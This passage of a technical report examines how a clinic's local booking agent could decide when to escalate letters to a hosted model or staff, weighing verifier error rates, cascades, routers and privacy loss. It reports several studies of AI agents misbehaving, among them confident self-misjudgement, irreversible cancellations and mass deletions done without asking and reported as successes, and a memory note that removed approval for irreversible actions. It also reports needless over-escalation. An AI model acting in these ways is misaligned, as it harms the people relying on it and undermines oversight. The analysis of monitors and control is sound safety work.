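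The false alarms do more harm if the supervisor changes the bookings itself. Even if it fixed all nine wrong bookings, it would also reconsider 59 correct ones. If it moved more than about one in six of those to a wrong date, the batch would have more errors than before. It is safer to let the supervisor flag a booking and have staff or a separate check decide whether to change it.

Verifiers differ widely in how often they accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In a different test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The clinic would probably prefer a strict supervisor, since rechecking a letter takes a few minutes and a missed follow-up can harm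 a patient. But staff may start ignoring frequent false alarms, as they might with Perplexity's privacy alerts.

Many false alarms come from the supervisor's own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the answers. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. A verifier that works this way can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options, the right answer is A, and the verifier believes it is B. It will accept every B and reject every A and C. Its acceptance rate for correct answers is then zero, and if the wrong answers are split evenly between B and C, its catch rate is 50%.

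The supervisor is most likely to be wrong itself on questions of fact. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most with maths and logic puzzles. Some of these, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. To check a factual answer, the verifier needs nearly the same knowledge as the model that gave it. The supervisor can easily check that a booking falls six weeks after a letter, but if it has to judge whether a patient on a particular drug should come back sooner, it may confidently apply the wrong rule to every similar letter.

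Both studies forced the verifier to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", so they don't show how often it would have chosen "don't know" if it could. The "escalate" verdict that Mane recommends would give the clinic's supervisor that option, and its instructions should ask it to quote the sentence that supports each rejection. The newest verifiers in any of these tests were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Today's hosted models are more capable, but so are the local models they would check, so the clinic can't assume that its catch rate would be higher. It could measure both rates by having the supervisor check a few hundred old or invented letters with known answers. Some of these should include real booking mistakes by the local agent, because planted mistakes alone would probably be too easy to catch.

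## What do cascades and routers show about when to use the stronger model?

A supervisor that checks every booking against its letter has to receive every letter. Most of the clinic's letters are simple, though, so the clinic could send only those the local model is likely to get wrong. Developers of hosted systems faced the same choice, but their aim was to avoid paying for an expensive model on easy questions. They built cascades, which try the weaker model first, and routers, which choose a model before either answers.

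In a cascade, the stronger model never receives the cases that the weaker one keeps. Suppose the local model gets ten of the 200 letters wrong, and the cascade sends the hosted model the 30 letters with the most doubtful answers. If six of the ten errors are among those 30, the hosted model can correct at most six. The other 170 letters stay private, but the four wrong appointments among them go uncorrected. A verifier that read all 200 letters could catch any of the ten errors, though it would miss some too. To estimate how many errors a cascade misses, the clinic's staff would have to check a random sample of the letters the local model kept.

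### From FrugalGPT to RouteLLM

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built an early cascade of commercial language models. After each answer, a small scoring model estimates how likely it is to be right. If g(q, a) is the score for question q and answer a, the cascade returns the answer when

g(q, a) ≥ τ,

and otherwise calls the next model. The threshold τ can differ from one model to the next.

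One of the paper's tests was to predict from a news headline which way the price of gold would move. GPT-J, a cheap model, answered first, and the cascade accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second cheap model with a threshold of 0.37, and it called GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can beat its strongest model because the models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right. The paper's better-known figure, a saving of up to 98%, comes from a different setting of the same system, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026).

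FrugalGPT's scoring model needs labelled examples of the task. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) instead has the weaker model check its own answer against the source text several times, and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as the score. In the paper's example, a passage says a Chinese emperor first drank tea in about 2737 BC. The model answered 1990, then rejected that answer when it checked the passage. The clinic could run this kind of check on its own machine without disclosing anything.

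These self-checks are unreliable, so AutoMix also learns from as few as 50 labelled examples how far to trust them. It aims for the highest value of

R = P − λC,

where P is performance, C is cost, and λ is a number the user chooses to say how much cost matters. It can also learn not to pass on questions that no model can solve. AutoMix cut costs by more than half at similar performance.

Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM, both from 2024, are routers. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained theirs mainly on about 65,000 votes by people who had compared two chatbots' answers. Hybrid LLM had learned from automatic quality scores. RouteLLM estimates the chance that the stronger model would give the better answer and calls that model if

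P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α.

Raising α saves money and lowers quality. In one test with GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral, a router had to send about 37% of the questions to GPT-4 to recover half of the quality gap between them. Choosing at random would have meant sending 50%.

Routers are faster than cascades because only one model runs. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025) considers cascades between a device and the cloud inefficient because they add delay and redundant calls. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) adds that a cascade saves little when the small model often fails, because each failure leads to a full call to the large one. These objections matter little at the clinic, where a letter can wait a minute and the local model costs only electricity. A cascade also lets the clinic check the local model's answer before it sends a letter to the hosted model.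 If the clinic did use a router, it would have to run it on its own machine, because a hosted router would receive all 200 letters.

### How many models a cascade needs

A clinic might consider a longer chain that goes from a small local model to a mid-sized hosted one and then to a frontier model. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested whether longer chains help. He used eight models, five benchmarks covering maths, knowledge and programming, and nine ways of scoring confidence. For each budget, he used half the questions to pick the best combination of models and thresholds, then tested it on the other half.

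Cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points. This is partly because longer cascades have more settings to tune, so they fit the first half of the questions too closely. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascade on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

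This suits a clinic that wants to send data to as few recipients as possible. The result comes from testing one pool of models on single questions with right or wrong answers, so a chain might still help with other work.

### Why a score that finds errors can still choose badly

The obvious way to judge a confidence score is to ask how well it separates the local model's right answers from its wrong ones. But sending a letter out helps only if the hosted model gets it right:

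| Letter | Local model | Hosted model | Does sending it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See again in six weeks" | Right | Right | No |
| Six weeks in the summary, changed to six months on page two | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| "Review once the scan is back", with the scan date in another system | Wrong | Wrong | No |

A good error detector gives low confidence to both the second letter and the third. Suppose four of the clinic's ten errors are like the second letter and six are like the third. With a perfect error detector, the clinic would send all ten letters to the hosted model. The model would fix four, and the clinic would have disclosed the other six without any benefit.

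Bouchard derives a formula for this. Let π₁ and π₂ be the shares of cases that the local and hosted models get right. Let A₁ be the AUROC with which the local model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ the AUROC with which the same confidence separates the hosted model's. Averaged over all possible shares of cases to send, the accuracy gained over choosing cases at random is

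π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the local model is right 60% of the time and the hosted model 80%, and A₁ is 0.9, so the score is excellent at finding the local model's errors. If the score barely predicts the hosted model's errors, with A₂ at 0.6, the gain is 0.24 × 0.4 − 0.16 × 0.1, or 8 points. If the score mostly reflects how hard the question is for any model, A₂ might also be 0.9, and the gain falls to 3.2 points even though A₁ is the same.

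Bouchard tested this with simulated scores, all with an A₁ of 0.9. When the score reflected only the current model's errors, it beat random choice by 3.2 to 5.7 points on the five benchmarks. When it reflected shared difficulty as much as possible, it beat random choice by at most 2.0 points and did slightly worse than random choice on three of the benchmarks. The real scores he tested had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for the first model's errors.

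A partial remedy is to train the score to predict whether the next model would do better. Bouchard compared two scores that used the same numerical summaries of the question and answer. On four benchmarks, the score trained to predict this benefit gained 1.3 to 2.7 points more than the one trained to predict errors, and on a fifth it gained about the same. To train such a score, the clinic would need both models' answers to a set of labelled letters, which could be invented to avoid disclosing real ones.

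### Asking the small model several times

Another way to measure doubt is to ask the local model the same question repeatedly and see whether it agrees with itself. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, sampled a small model ten times per question and grouped the answers by meaning. If p₁ to pₘ are the shares of answers in each group, the disagreement, called semantic entropy, is

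H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₘ log pₘ).

If all ten answers are "six weeks", H is zero. If seven are "six weeks" and three are "six months", H is 0.61, using natural logarithms. H is also zero when the model makes the same mistake every time, so the measure can't detect such mistakes.

The researchers paired a Gemma model of 1 billion parameters with one of 12 billion on 250 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Disagreement identified the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, and with 0.863 on a second sample of 150 problems. It was worse at identifying which problems the large model would fix, with AUROCs of 0.734 on the first sample and 0.648 on the second.

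The score still helped the system choose which problems to pass to the large model. The small model was right on 37.2% of the problems and the large one on 48.4%. Passing on the 56% of problems with the most disagreement gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for passing on the same number at random. The system beat the large model alone because it kept some of the small model's correct answers on problems the large model would have gotten wrong.

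#### A rule that needed no model

An earlier test by the same researchers had looked just as good. On invented arithmetic problems, disagreement found the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. But a simple rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations in the problem scored 0.839 and 0.830 without calling any model. On GSM8K, a comparable measure of difficulty reached only 0.649, although the researchers took it from the worked solutions, which a real system wouldn't have.

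A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a score adds anything to what the text already shows. Before building anything more elaborate, the clinic could try a simple text rule, such as forwarding every letter that contains two different intervals or the word "scan" or "results". If a rule like that finds the errors as well as ten samples do, the clinic doesn't need the samples.

The researchers also report that on a small trial set from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions because neither knew the facts. No score could have helped on those questions. Looking up the answer might solve that problem where a larger model doesn't. Likewise, when a letter depends on a scan date, the clinic's agent should search the scan system before it asks a hosted model for help.

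#### When sampling costs more than it saves

Repeated sampling has a price even for the questions that the small model keeps. Let k be the number of samples, r the share of questions passed on, and γ the cost of one answer from the large model, measured in answers from the small one. The cascade costs k + rγ per question, and always calling the large model costs γ. The cascade is therefore cheaper only if

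γ > k / (1 − r).

A cascade that samples the small model ten times and passes 56% of questions to the large one breaks even only if the large model costs about 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues put the ratio at about 12, based on the models' sizes, so their cascade cost 39% more than calling the large model every time. Using five samples instead removed the extra cost and detected errors just as well. Four settings with three or five samples were both cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone.

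The condition is easier to meet when the small model runs on the user's own machine. If a hosted answer costs 5 cents and a local sample uses a tenth of a cent of electricity, γ is 50, and ten samples save money as long as fewer than 80% of the letters are sent to the hosted model. Sampling locally also discloses nothing, so a clinic that cares more about privacy than electricity could accept the extra cost even when sampling doesn't save money.

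### A weak first judge passes on most cases

The savings depend on how well the weaker model's confidence predicts its errors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested this with decision models, which return a probability for a fixed question, such as which of two answers is better, without writing any text. A decision model judged every pair of answers, and the cascade passed the uncertain pairs to Claude Opus 5.5. Subramanian used 30% of the prompts to set each threshold for passing pairs on, aiming to come within one point of Opus, and tested it on the rest.

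| First judge | Test | Passed to Opus | Accuracy compared with Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 80% | Within 1 point |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 67% | 5 points lower |
| Jev 1.14 | LLMBar | 10% | 1 point lower |
| Jev 1.14 | JudgeBench | 60% | 2 points lower |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | LLMBar | 17% | The same |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | JudgeBench | 41% | 3 points lower |

Kev-4B, the weak first judge, had to send most of the pairs to the stronger judge, and on JudgeBench even that wasn't enough to match the stronger judge's results. It is less accurate than the other two first judges and worse at detecting its own errors, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.90 for the others. A clinic with a weak first judge would disclose most of its letters and still get worse results than if it disclosed all of them.

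Kev-4B was also the only one of the three that ran locally in this study. Jev and pplx-decider ran as hosted services, so a clinic that used them that way would send every letter to the first judge's provider. The clinic would need a local model of similar quality to get the low rates in the table.

Some of the thresholds failed on the test questions. On a third benchmark, the sample used to set Kev-4B's threshold happened to be easier than the rest, so the cascade escalated only 16% of the cases and scored 17 points below Opus. Subramanian concludes that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labelled examples of the actual work.

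### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal methods turn a set of labelled examples into a guarantee about the threshold. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, describe a version that the clinic could apply to its local model as follows:

1. Choose a threshold and an error limit, such as 5%, and don't change them afterwards.
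2. Run the cascade on n labelled letters that played no part in choosing the threshold. Count the letters, m, that the local model kept and got wrong.
3. Use the threshold only if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the limit.

The added 1s count as one extra letter that the model got wrong, which corrects for the limited number of examples. With 200 labelled letters and a limit of 5%, the local model may keep at most nine wrong answers. For a limit of 1%, the clinic needs at least 99 labelled letters, even if the model makes no mistakes.

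The guarantee is that, on average, the share of all letters that the local model keeps and gets wrong stays within the limit. The total includes letters that the cascade passes on. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model keeps 10 of 100 questions and gets two of those wrong, so its risk by this measure is 2%, although 20% of the answers it kept are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single letter or type of letter, so all the errors could fall on patients waiting for scans. A limit of 5% still allows the clinic's original ten wrong appointments.

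The labelled letters must also resemble the future ones so closely that nobody could tell from the results which were which. This condition fails if a hospital changes its letter template. In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) set thresholds from 500 examples per task and model, with a target error rate of 5%. They observed an error rate of 4.2% (uncertainty range 2.5% to 6.6%), which rose to 8.1% when they switched to a different subject area. They recommend treating a conformal threshold as a starting point and monitoring the results.

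The error limits in published tests can be too loose to be useful. Sun and colleagues report their main results at a limit of 45%. On one of their benchmarks, the weakest model was wrong only 25% of the time, so a cascade that accepted all of that model's answers would have stayed within the limit.

### P3Defer and the decision to mask

All of these systems count money or computing as the cost of calling the stronger model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserved LLM Cascade via CoT-enhanced Policy Learning*, added disclosure to the calculation. Their system, P3Defer, has the local model answer first, and then a trained component chooses one of three actions: keep the answer, send the question to the server, or mask its private words and send the rest. Training rewards it according to

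R = quality + λ × privacy,

where quality measures how good the final answer is, privacy depends on what leaks, and λ sets how much privacy counts.

To mask a question, P3Defer compares its words with a stored list of private words and replaces those with the same or similar spelling. One of the three tests was to summarize patients' medical questions. The table compares P3Defer with three cascades that lack the privacy term. The score measures overlap with summaries written by people:

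| How the system decides | Questions sent | Private words leaked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model states its confidence | 96.2% | 97.6% | 62.0 |
| Token probabilities, after training | 97.3% | 70.1% | 63.0 |
| TREACLE, a trained policy for cost and quality | 80.6% | 70.5% | 63.2 |
| P3Defer | 69.7% | 23.9% | 63.9 |

P3Defer leaked about a third as many private words as the next best system, with no loss of quality. Most of the reduction seems to come from masking, since P3Defer still sent out more than two thirds of the questions. The local model scored only 35.3 alone, which was a strong reason to send them.

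The P3Defer test used Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, with the larger one as the server. A clinic could run both on a desktop computer today, and a better local model would need help less often. P3Defer also uses a list of private words fixed in advance, so it can miss a name that isn't on the list.

### A rule that includes the privacy loss

P3Defer hides the trade-off between quality and privacy inside its training. The clinic can write it down instead. Let V be the value of a correct appointment compared with a wrong one, F the provider's fee, and L the loss from disclosing the letter, all in dollars. If the agent keeps the letter, the expected value is

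V × P(local right).

If it sends the letter and uses the hosted model's answer, the expected value is

V × P(hosted right) − F − L.

The cases that both models get right cancel out when we subtract one from the other. What remains is the chance that the hosted model fixes a wrong answer, minus the chance that it spoils a correct one. Call this difference the net chance, Δ. The agent should send the letter if

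V × Δ > F + L, or Δ > (F + L)/V.

Suppose a wrong appointment costs $20 to put right and the fee is 5 cents. The required net chance depends almost entirely on the price of privacy:

| Privacy loss per letter | Net chance needed |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.25% |
| $1 | 5.25% |
| $5 | 25.25% |

If the clinic put no price on privacy, it would send the hosted model nearly every letter that raised any doubt. At a price of $5 per letter sent, sending is worthwhile only if, for every four letters, the hosted model fixes at least one more than it spoils.

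The rule depends on both models' chances of being right, not just the local model's confidence. If the local model has a 70% chance of being right about a letter and the hosted model has a 90% chance, the net chance is 20%, and the clinic should send the letter at a privacy loss of $1 but not at $5. If both models have a 50% chance, the net chance is zero, and the letter should stay on the device however small the privacy loss, even though the local model is less confident about it than about the first letter.

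In the GSM8K test, when the system escalated 56% of the problems to the large model, 4.3% of those escalated went from a correct answer by the small model to a wrong one by the large model.

#### Masking and staff as alternatives

Masking a letter lowers the privacy loss, but it can also lower the chance that the hosted model gets the appointment right. Staff can read the letter without disclosing it to anyone outside, at the cost of their time. The table compares these options for a letter that the local model has a 70% chance of getting right. The figures are invented:

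| Option | Chance of a correct appointment | Fee or staff time | Privacy loss | Gain over keeping the local answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full letter | 90% | $0.05 | $5 | −$1.05 |
| Mask it, then send | 85% | $0.05 | $1 | $1.95 |
| Ask a member of staff | 98% | $2 | $0 | $3.60 |

Staff are the best choice here as long as checking a letter costs no more than $3.65. A cascade limited to two models would not include this option.

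#### Estimating the net chance

The clinic can estimate the net chance by testing both models on labelled, invented letters, grouped by how confident the local model is. Suppose that among 100 low-confidence letters, the hosted model fixes 30 and spoils four. The net chance is 26%, just enough to justify sending such letters at a privacy loss of $5. If it fixes eight and spoils two among 100 medium-confidence letters, the net chance is 6%, which justifies a privacy loss of $1 but not $5. Estimates from 100 letters are rough, so the clinic shouldn't rely on a result that only just passes.

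#### Who sets the price

As the controller of the letters, the clinic has to decide how much weight the router gives privacy. It should consult patients or their representatives, because patients bear most of the harm if something leaks. The provider earns the fee, so it would benefit if privacy got little weight. A developer who ships a router with a default threshold based only on money has in effect given privacy no weight.

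The price should vary with the letter. It might be 50 cents for a letter about a sprained ankle and $50 for one about an HIV test. An appointment worth $20 would then never justify sending the letter about the HIV test. If a patient has refused to let the clinic share their data, or the law forbids it, the letter can't be sent, whatever the formula gives. Stronger protection on the server, such as an enclave, would justify a lower price.

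A clinic that finds a dollar figure too arbitrary can set a limit instead, such as 20 letters a week. It would send the 20 with the highest net chance if all letters are equally sensitive, and otherwise favor letters with a high net chance relative to the privacy lost by sending them. Bouchard proves a similar result for money. At the best thresholds in a longer cascade, borderline cases at each stage bring the same expected gain in accuracy per dollar.

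The privacy loss from asking the stronger model for help can also change during a task, because it depends on what the provider already knows. An agent that asks halfway through may have to send its trace along with its request, so the same help discloses more than it would have at the start.

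## Can a local agent tell that it needs help in the middle of a task?

Routers and cascades usually decide once per question. An agent works through many steps, and a problem may appear only after several. By then the agent may have acted on a mistake, and its trace may hold a lot of private data.

### What changes over many steps

Small error rates build up over a task. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ. Suppose the clinic's agent handles each letter in five steps: opening it, reading it, searching the calendar, booking a slot and sending the notice. If each step works 99% of the time, the agent handles about 95% of the letters correctly, which again leaves about ten of the 200 patients with a wrong appointment. This estimate is rough because agents sometimes repair their errors, and sometimes one error leads to others.

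Some steps also can't be undone. The clinic can move a booking but can't unsend a notice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's wrong answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's wrong action has effects that outlast the conversation. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) considers tasks with irreversible actions that must succeed with a set probability. In its tool-use test, no model met that requirement on tasks longer than about nine steps. The paper recommends having a person confirm the irreversible step instead of looking for a better model.

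A late handover can also disclose more. If the clinic's agent handles the batch in one session and requests help at letter 80, its full trace contains all 80 letters.

### How much of the trace to hand over

Sending the full trace may not even help. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a weaker model start on 500 real software problems and a stronger one take over partway through. They tested a Claude pair (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and a GPT pair (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol). The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models the handover closed, with the average cost per task:

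| What the stronger model inherits | Gap closed, Claude | Cost, Claude | Gap closed, GPT | Cost, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full trace and the edited files | 47% | $1.61 | 36% | $0.36 |
| The weaker model's summary and the edited files | 60% | $0.75 | 40% | $0.27 |
| The edited files only | 64% | $0.81 | 84% | $0.50 |
| Nothing, so it starts again | 100% | $0.90 | 100% | $0.51 |

In the last row, the stronger model does the entire task itself, so it closes the whole gap by definition. The cost includes the weaker model's wasted work, but for the Claude pair this was cheaper than continuing from the full trace. The weaker model's trace seems to hinder the stronger model.

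Handing a task over later can make the larger model less likely to solve it. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested handovers on long programming tasks from Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a good desktop computer, to larger models. GLM-5.3 solved 61.1% of the tasks alone. When it received the whole conversation, it solved 51.3% after taking over from Qwen 30% of the way through the run, and 38.9% after taking over at 75%. With the history in a searchable log file instead, it solved 62.8% after the early handover and 53.1% after the late one. GPT-5.6 Sol lost less from a late handover, solving 67.3% with the log file compared with 68.1% alone.

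A searchable log could also suit private data, because software on the device could check each record before the hosted model receives it. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

A trace is more useful when it contains evidence that took work to find. Ganz and colleagues found that, with the full trace, the GPT pair closed 95.8% of the gap on web research questions. For the clinic, this suggests sending the difficult letter with the few facts the agent has found, such as a scan date, but not the agent's reasoning or the other letters. The hosted model would also need a record of any notice the agent has already sent, because it can't start from a clean state.

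### The threshold for asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when an agent should pass a decision to a person. If the agent has a chance p of being right, acting costs on average (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Asking costs the person's time. The agent should therefore ask when

p < 1 − (handover cost / error cost).

If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75%. At the clinic, where a wrong appointment costs $20 and a staff check costs $2, it is 90%.

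The researchers tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films, with moral dilemmas as an extra check. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case over. Most prompts included a note giving the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for that type of case. By varying this accuracy, the researchers found the level at which each model handed over half of its cases.

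These implicit thresholds differed widely, even within a model family, and size didn't predict which model would be more cautious. The threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the 397-billion-parameter version, but 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for GPT-5-mini.

The researchers then removed the note to see how the models estimated their own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another. If the clinic's agent were overconfident by 15 points, a 90% threshold would work like a 75% one.

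#### What prompting and training fixed

With a four-to-one cost ratio, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62.0% of the time. Telling it the ratio raised this to 63.9%, and letting it reason at length had no effect by itself. Doing both raised it to 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that read the accuracy from the note and calculated the expected cost. It then made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which they had left out of its training. But without the note, its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one ratio, because it made up an accuracy figure and used it in the calculation. Training had taught it to apply the rule but not to judge its own chance of being right, which a clinic's agent would have to do because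 its letters come with no such note.

#### When the helper is another model

The study treats the person as always right, because the correct answer is whatever a person had decided. A hosted model can be wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives the threshold for that case. If the stronger model is right with probability q, and finishing the local attempt costs almost nothing, the agent should ask when

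p < q − (handover cost / error cost).

This threshold restates the net-chance rule from the discussion of cascades. If the hosted model is right 90% of the time and sending the letter costs $5.05 in fees and lost privacy, the threshold is about 65%. If the agent has since added a second patient's letter to the trace, doubling the cost, the threshold falls to about 40%, so a doubt that would have justified asking at the start may no longer do so.

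The overconfidence should carry over to this setting, since it concerns how the agent judges itself, not who helps it. Excessive caution would do more harm here than in the study. Llama 3.3 70B handed over more than half of its cases even when its stated accuracy was close to 100%. That wastes staff time if a person helps, but it discloses most of the letters if a hosted model does. The study covers only single yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't test whether an agent notices trouble that develops over many steps.

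### Three systems that watch for trouble

**Uncertainty while writing.** In Shaikh's method, the local model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success. Suppose the estimate starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model's writing then shows a kind of hesitation that is twice as common in failed answers as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, or 43%. When the estimate falls below the threshold, the model stops and hands over the task.

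The test used a simpler estimate, based on running averages of the model's certainty about each token. At the start of a task, the estimate predicted success or failure about as well as guessing (an AUROC of 0.51), but its AUROC rose to 0.76 by the end. An agent that asks for help early is therefore acting on weaker evidence. To reach the same accuracy, the system still needed 30% less computing than one that waited for finished answers. The stronger model also failed 44% of the tasks that the weaker one failed.

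The test used one set of short programming tasks, one pair of models and a fixed threshold. The stronger model solved each task from the beginning, so the test doesn't show how well it would continue a half-finished attempt.

**Signs of being stuck.** *TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) adds up warning signs from the agent's actions, including repetition, invalid actions, uncertainty and steps that change nothing. When the total, combined with features of the task, passes a threshold, the stronger model takes over for the rest of the task. To train the system, Lei and Huang ran both models on each task. When only the stronger one succeeded, a third model marked the steps where a handover would probably have helped.

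In one household task, the agent had to put a clean ladle on a table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. The stronger model took over after nine actions and finished in six more. Across 274 such text-based tasks, the system solved 159, while a rule that always handed over after 16 actions solved 137 at about the same cost. In a rerun with more complete data, the system solved 153 and the rule solved 141, but the system cost more.

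The risk total can't fall when the agent makes progress, and the weaker model never gets control back. The best moment to hand over is also uncertain. On 34 tasks, the stronger model solved 21 when it took over at the recommended step and 23 when it took over three steps earlier.

**Resemblance to past failures.** LEASH, by Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, looks inside the local model, which is possible because its weights are open. At each step it takes the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers produced during the computation, and calculates

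u = d²(successes) − d²(failures),

where each d is the distance from the current state to the average state in past successes or failures. A high u means that the step resembles past failures. LEASH checks this before the task and after each action. After a handover, the local model keeps watching, and a high score makes the hosted model reconsider its next action.

On 262 computer-use tasks, LEASH with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as Claude Opus 5 alone and cost 19% less. LEASH succeeded on 73.7% of tasks, compared with 61.7% when the same share of tasks was handed over at random. But the check during the task was weak, with AUROCs of 0.575 and 0.609 for the two local models reported. Wang and colleagues note that the score predicts whether the local model will fail, not whether the hosted model would do better, and that they tested only one benchmark.

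| | Shaikh's system | TACIT-Switch | LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Stronger model | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 5 |
| Success of the weaker model alone | 62.3% | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| Success with handovers | 74.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| Success of the stronger model alone | 80.9% | 59.5% | 72.9% |
| Tasks handed over | 37% | 93% | 64% |
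| What a handover includes | By design, the partial reasoning and tool results | Up to 4,000 characters of history | Up to six recent steps with screenshots |

None of the three counts disclosure as a drawback. TACIT-Switch kept only 20 of the 274 tasks away from the stronger model. LEASH discloses more than its handover rate suggests, because Claude Opus 5 also splits every task into parts and checks screenshots during the work. The provider therefore receives material even from the 36% of tasks that the local agent finishes. To prevent this, a clinic would have to use a local model for the splitting and checking too, and nobody has measured how well LEASH would then work.

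### What each trigger misses

#### The agent's own judgement

The simplest trigger is an instruction telling the agent to ask for help when it is unsure. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the agent's model estimated the chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. After the work was finished, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) also found that eight models generally overestimated how much of a task they had completed.

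Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs helps somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, the share of failed solutions it confidently approved fell from 72% to 45%.

An agent can also notice a problem and carry on without asking. In one setting of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a Qwen model made irreversible cancellations even though the request matched more than one item. In 63% of those runs it mentioned the other match, but only after cancelling. An old instruction can also stop an agent from asking. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent not to ask before deleting one unimportant file, and the agent saved a note to act without approval "even for irreversible actions". At the clinic, a hurried "just book it" could similarly stop the agent from asking questions in every later batch.

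With this trigger, the supervisor never receives the agent's confident mistakes. An agent that confidently misreads "six months" as "six weeks" will not ask for help.

#### A monitor on the device

A separate monitor doesn't depend on the agent asking for help. It works best when the agent repeats itself, produces errors or stops making progress. It misses mistakes that look like normal work. For example, an agent that misreads an interval can still run smoothly and end with a valid booking. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) gives an example from programming. When files had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of them without raising an error.

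A monitor that learns from past runs can also miss a new kind of failure. If it blocks handovers that involve sensitive data, as MAI-UI's does, it may detect a failure and still not hand the task to the hosted model.

It also matters whether the check comes before or after the action. In the household tasks, TACIT-Switch checked each action after the agent had carried it out, which at the clinic would be too late to stop a notice. In a separate data-analysis test, TACIT-Switch checked the proposed action before the agent carried it out, and could discard it.

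#### Fixed rules

A fixed rule stops the agent before certain actions, however confident it is. The clinic could require a review before any notice, payment or deletion. *AgentAbstain* (2026) shows why this is useful. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking and reported success. The deleted items included a folder it had just created. In another case, only a lack of funds stopped a $5 million transfer.

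Agents can undo correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a rule that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again reduced this damage by about 72%. The agents still often accepted the false accusation, because the rule covered only their actions.

Software can also check whether an action is valid. In Althoubi's test on 9,930 typed commands, fixed checks caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. But such a check would pass a properly formatted notice with the wrong date.

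The rule should also specify who reviews the action. *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes an agent that lacks permission from one that lacks a fact. A hosted model can't give permission on the clinic's behalf or supply a scan date that exists only in the hospital's system, but staff can do both. Having the hosted model review every notice would disclose nearly all the letters, although a request triggered by a fixed rule doesn't reveal which letters the agent found difficult.

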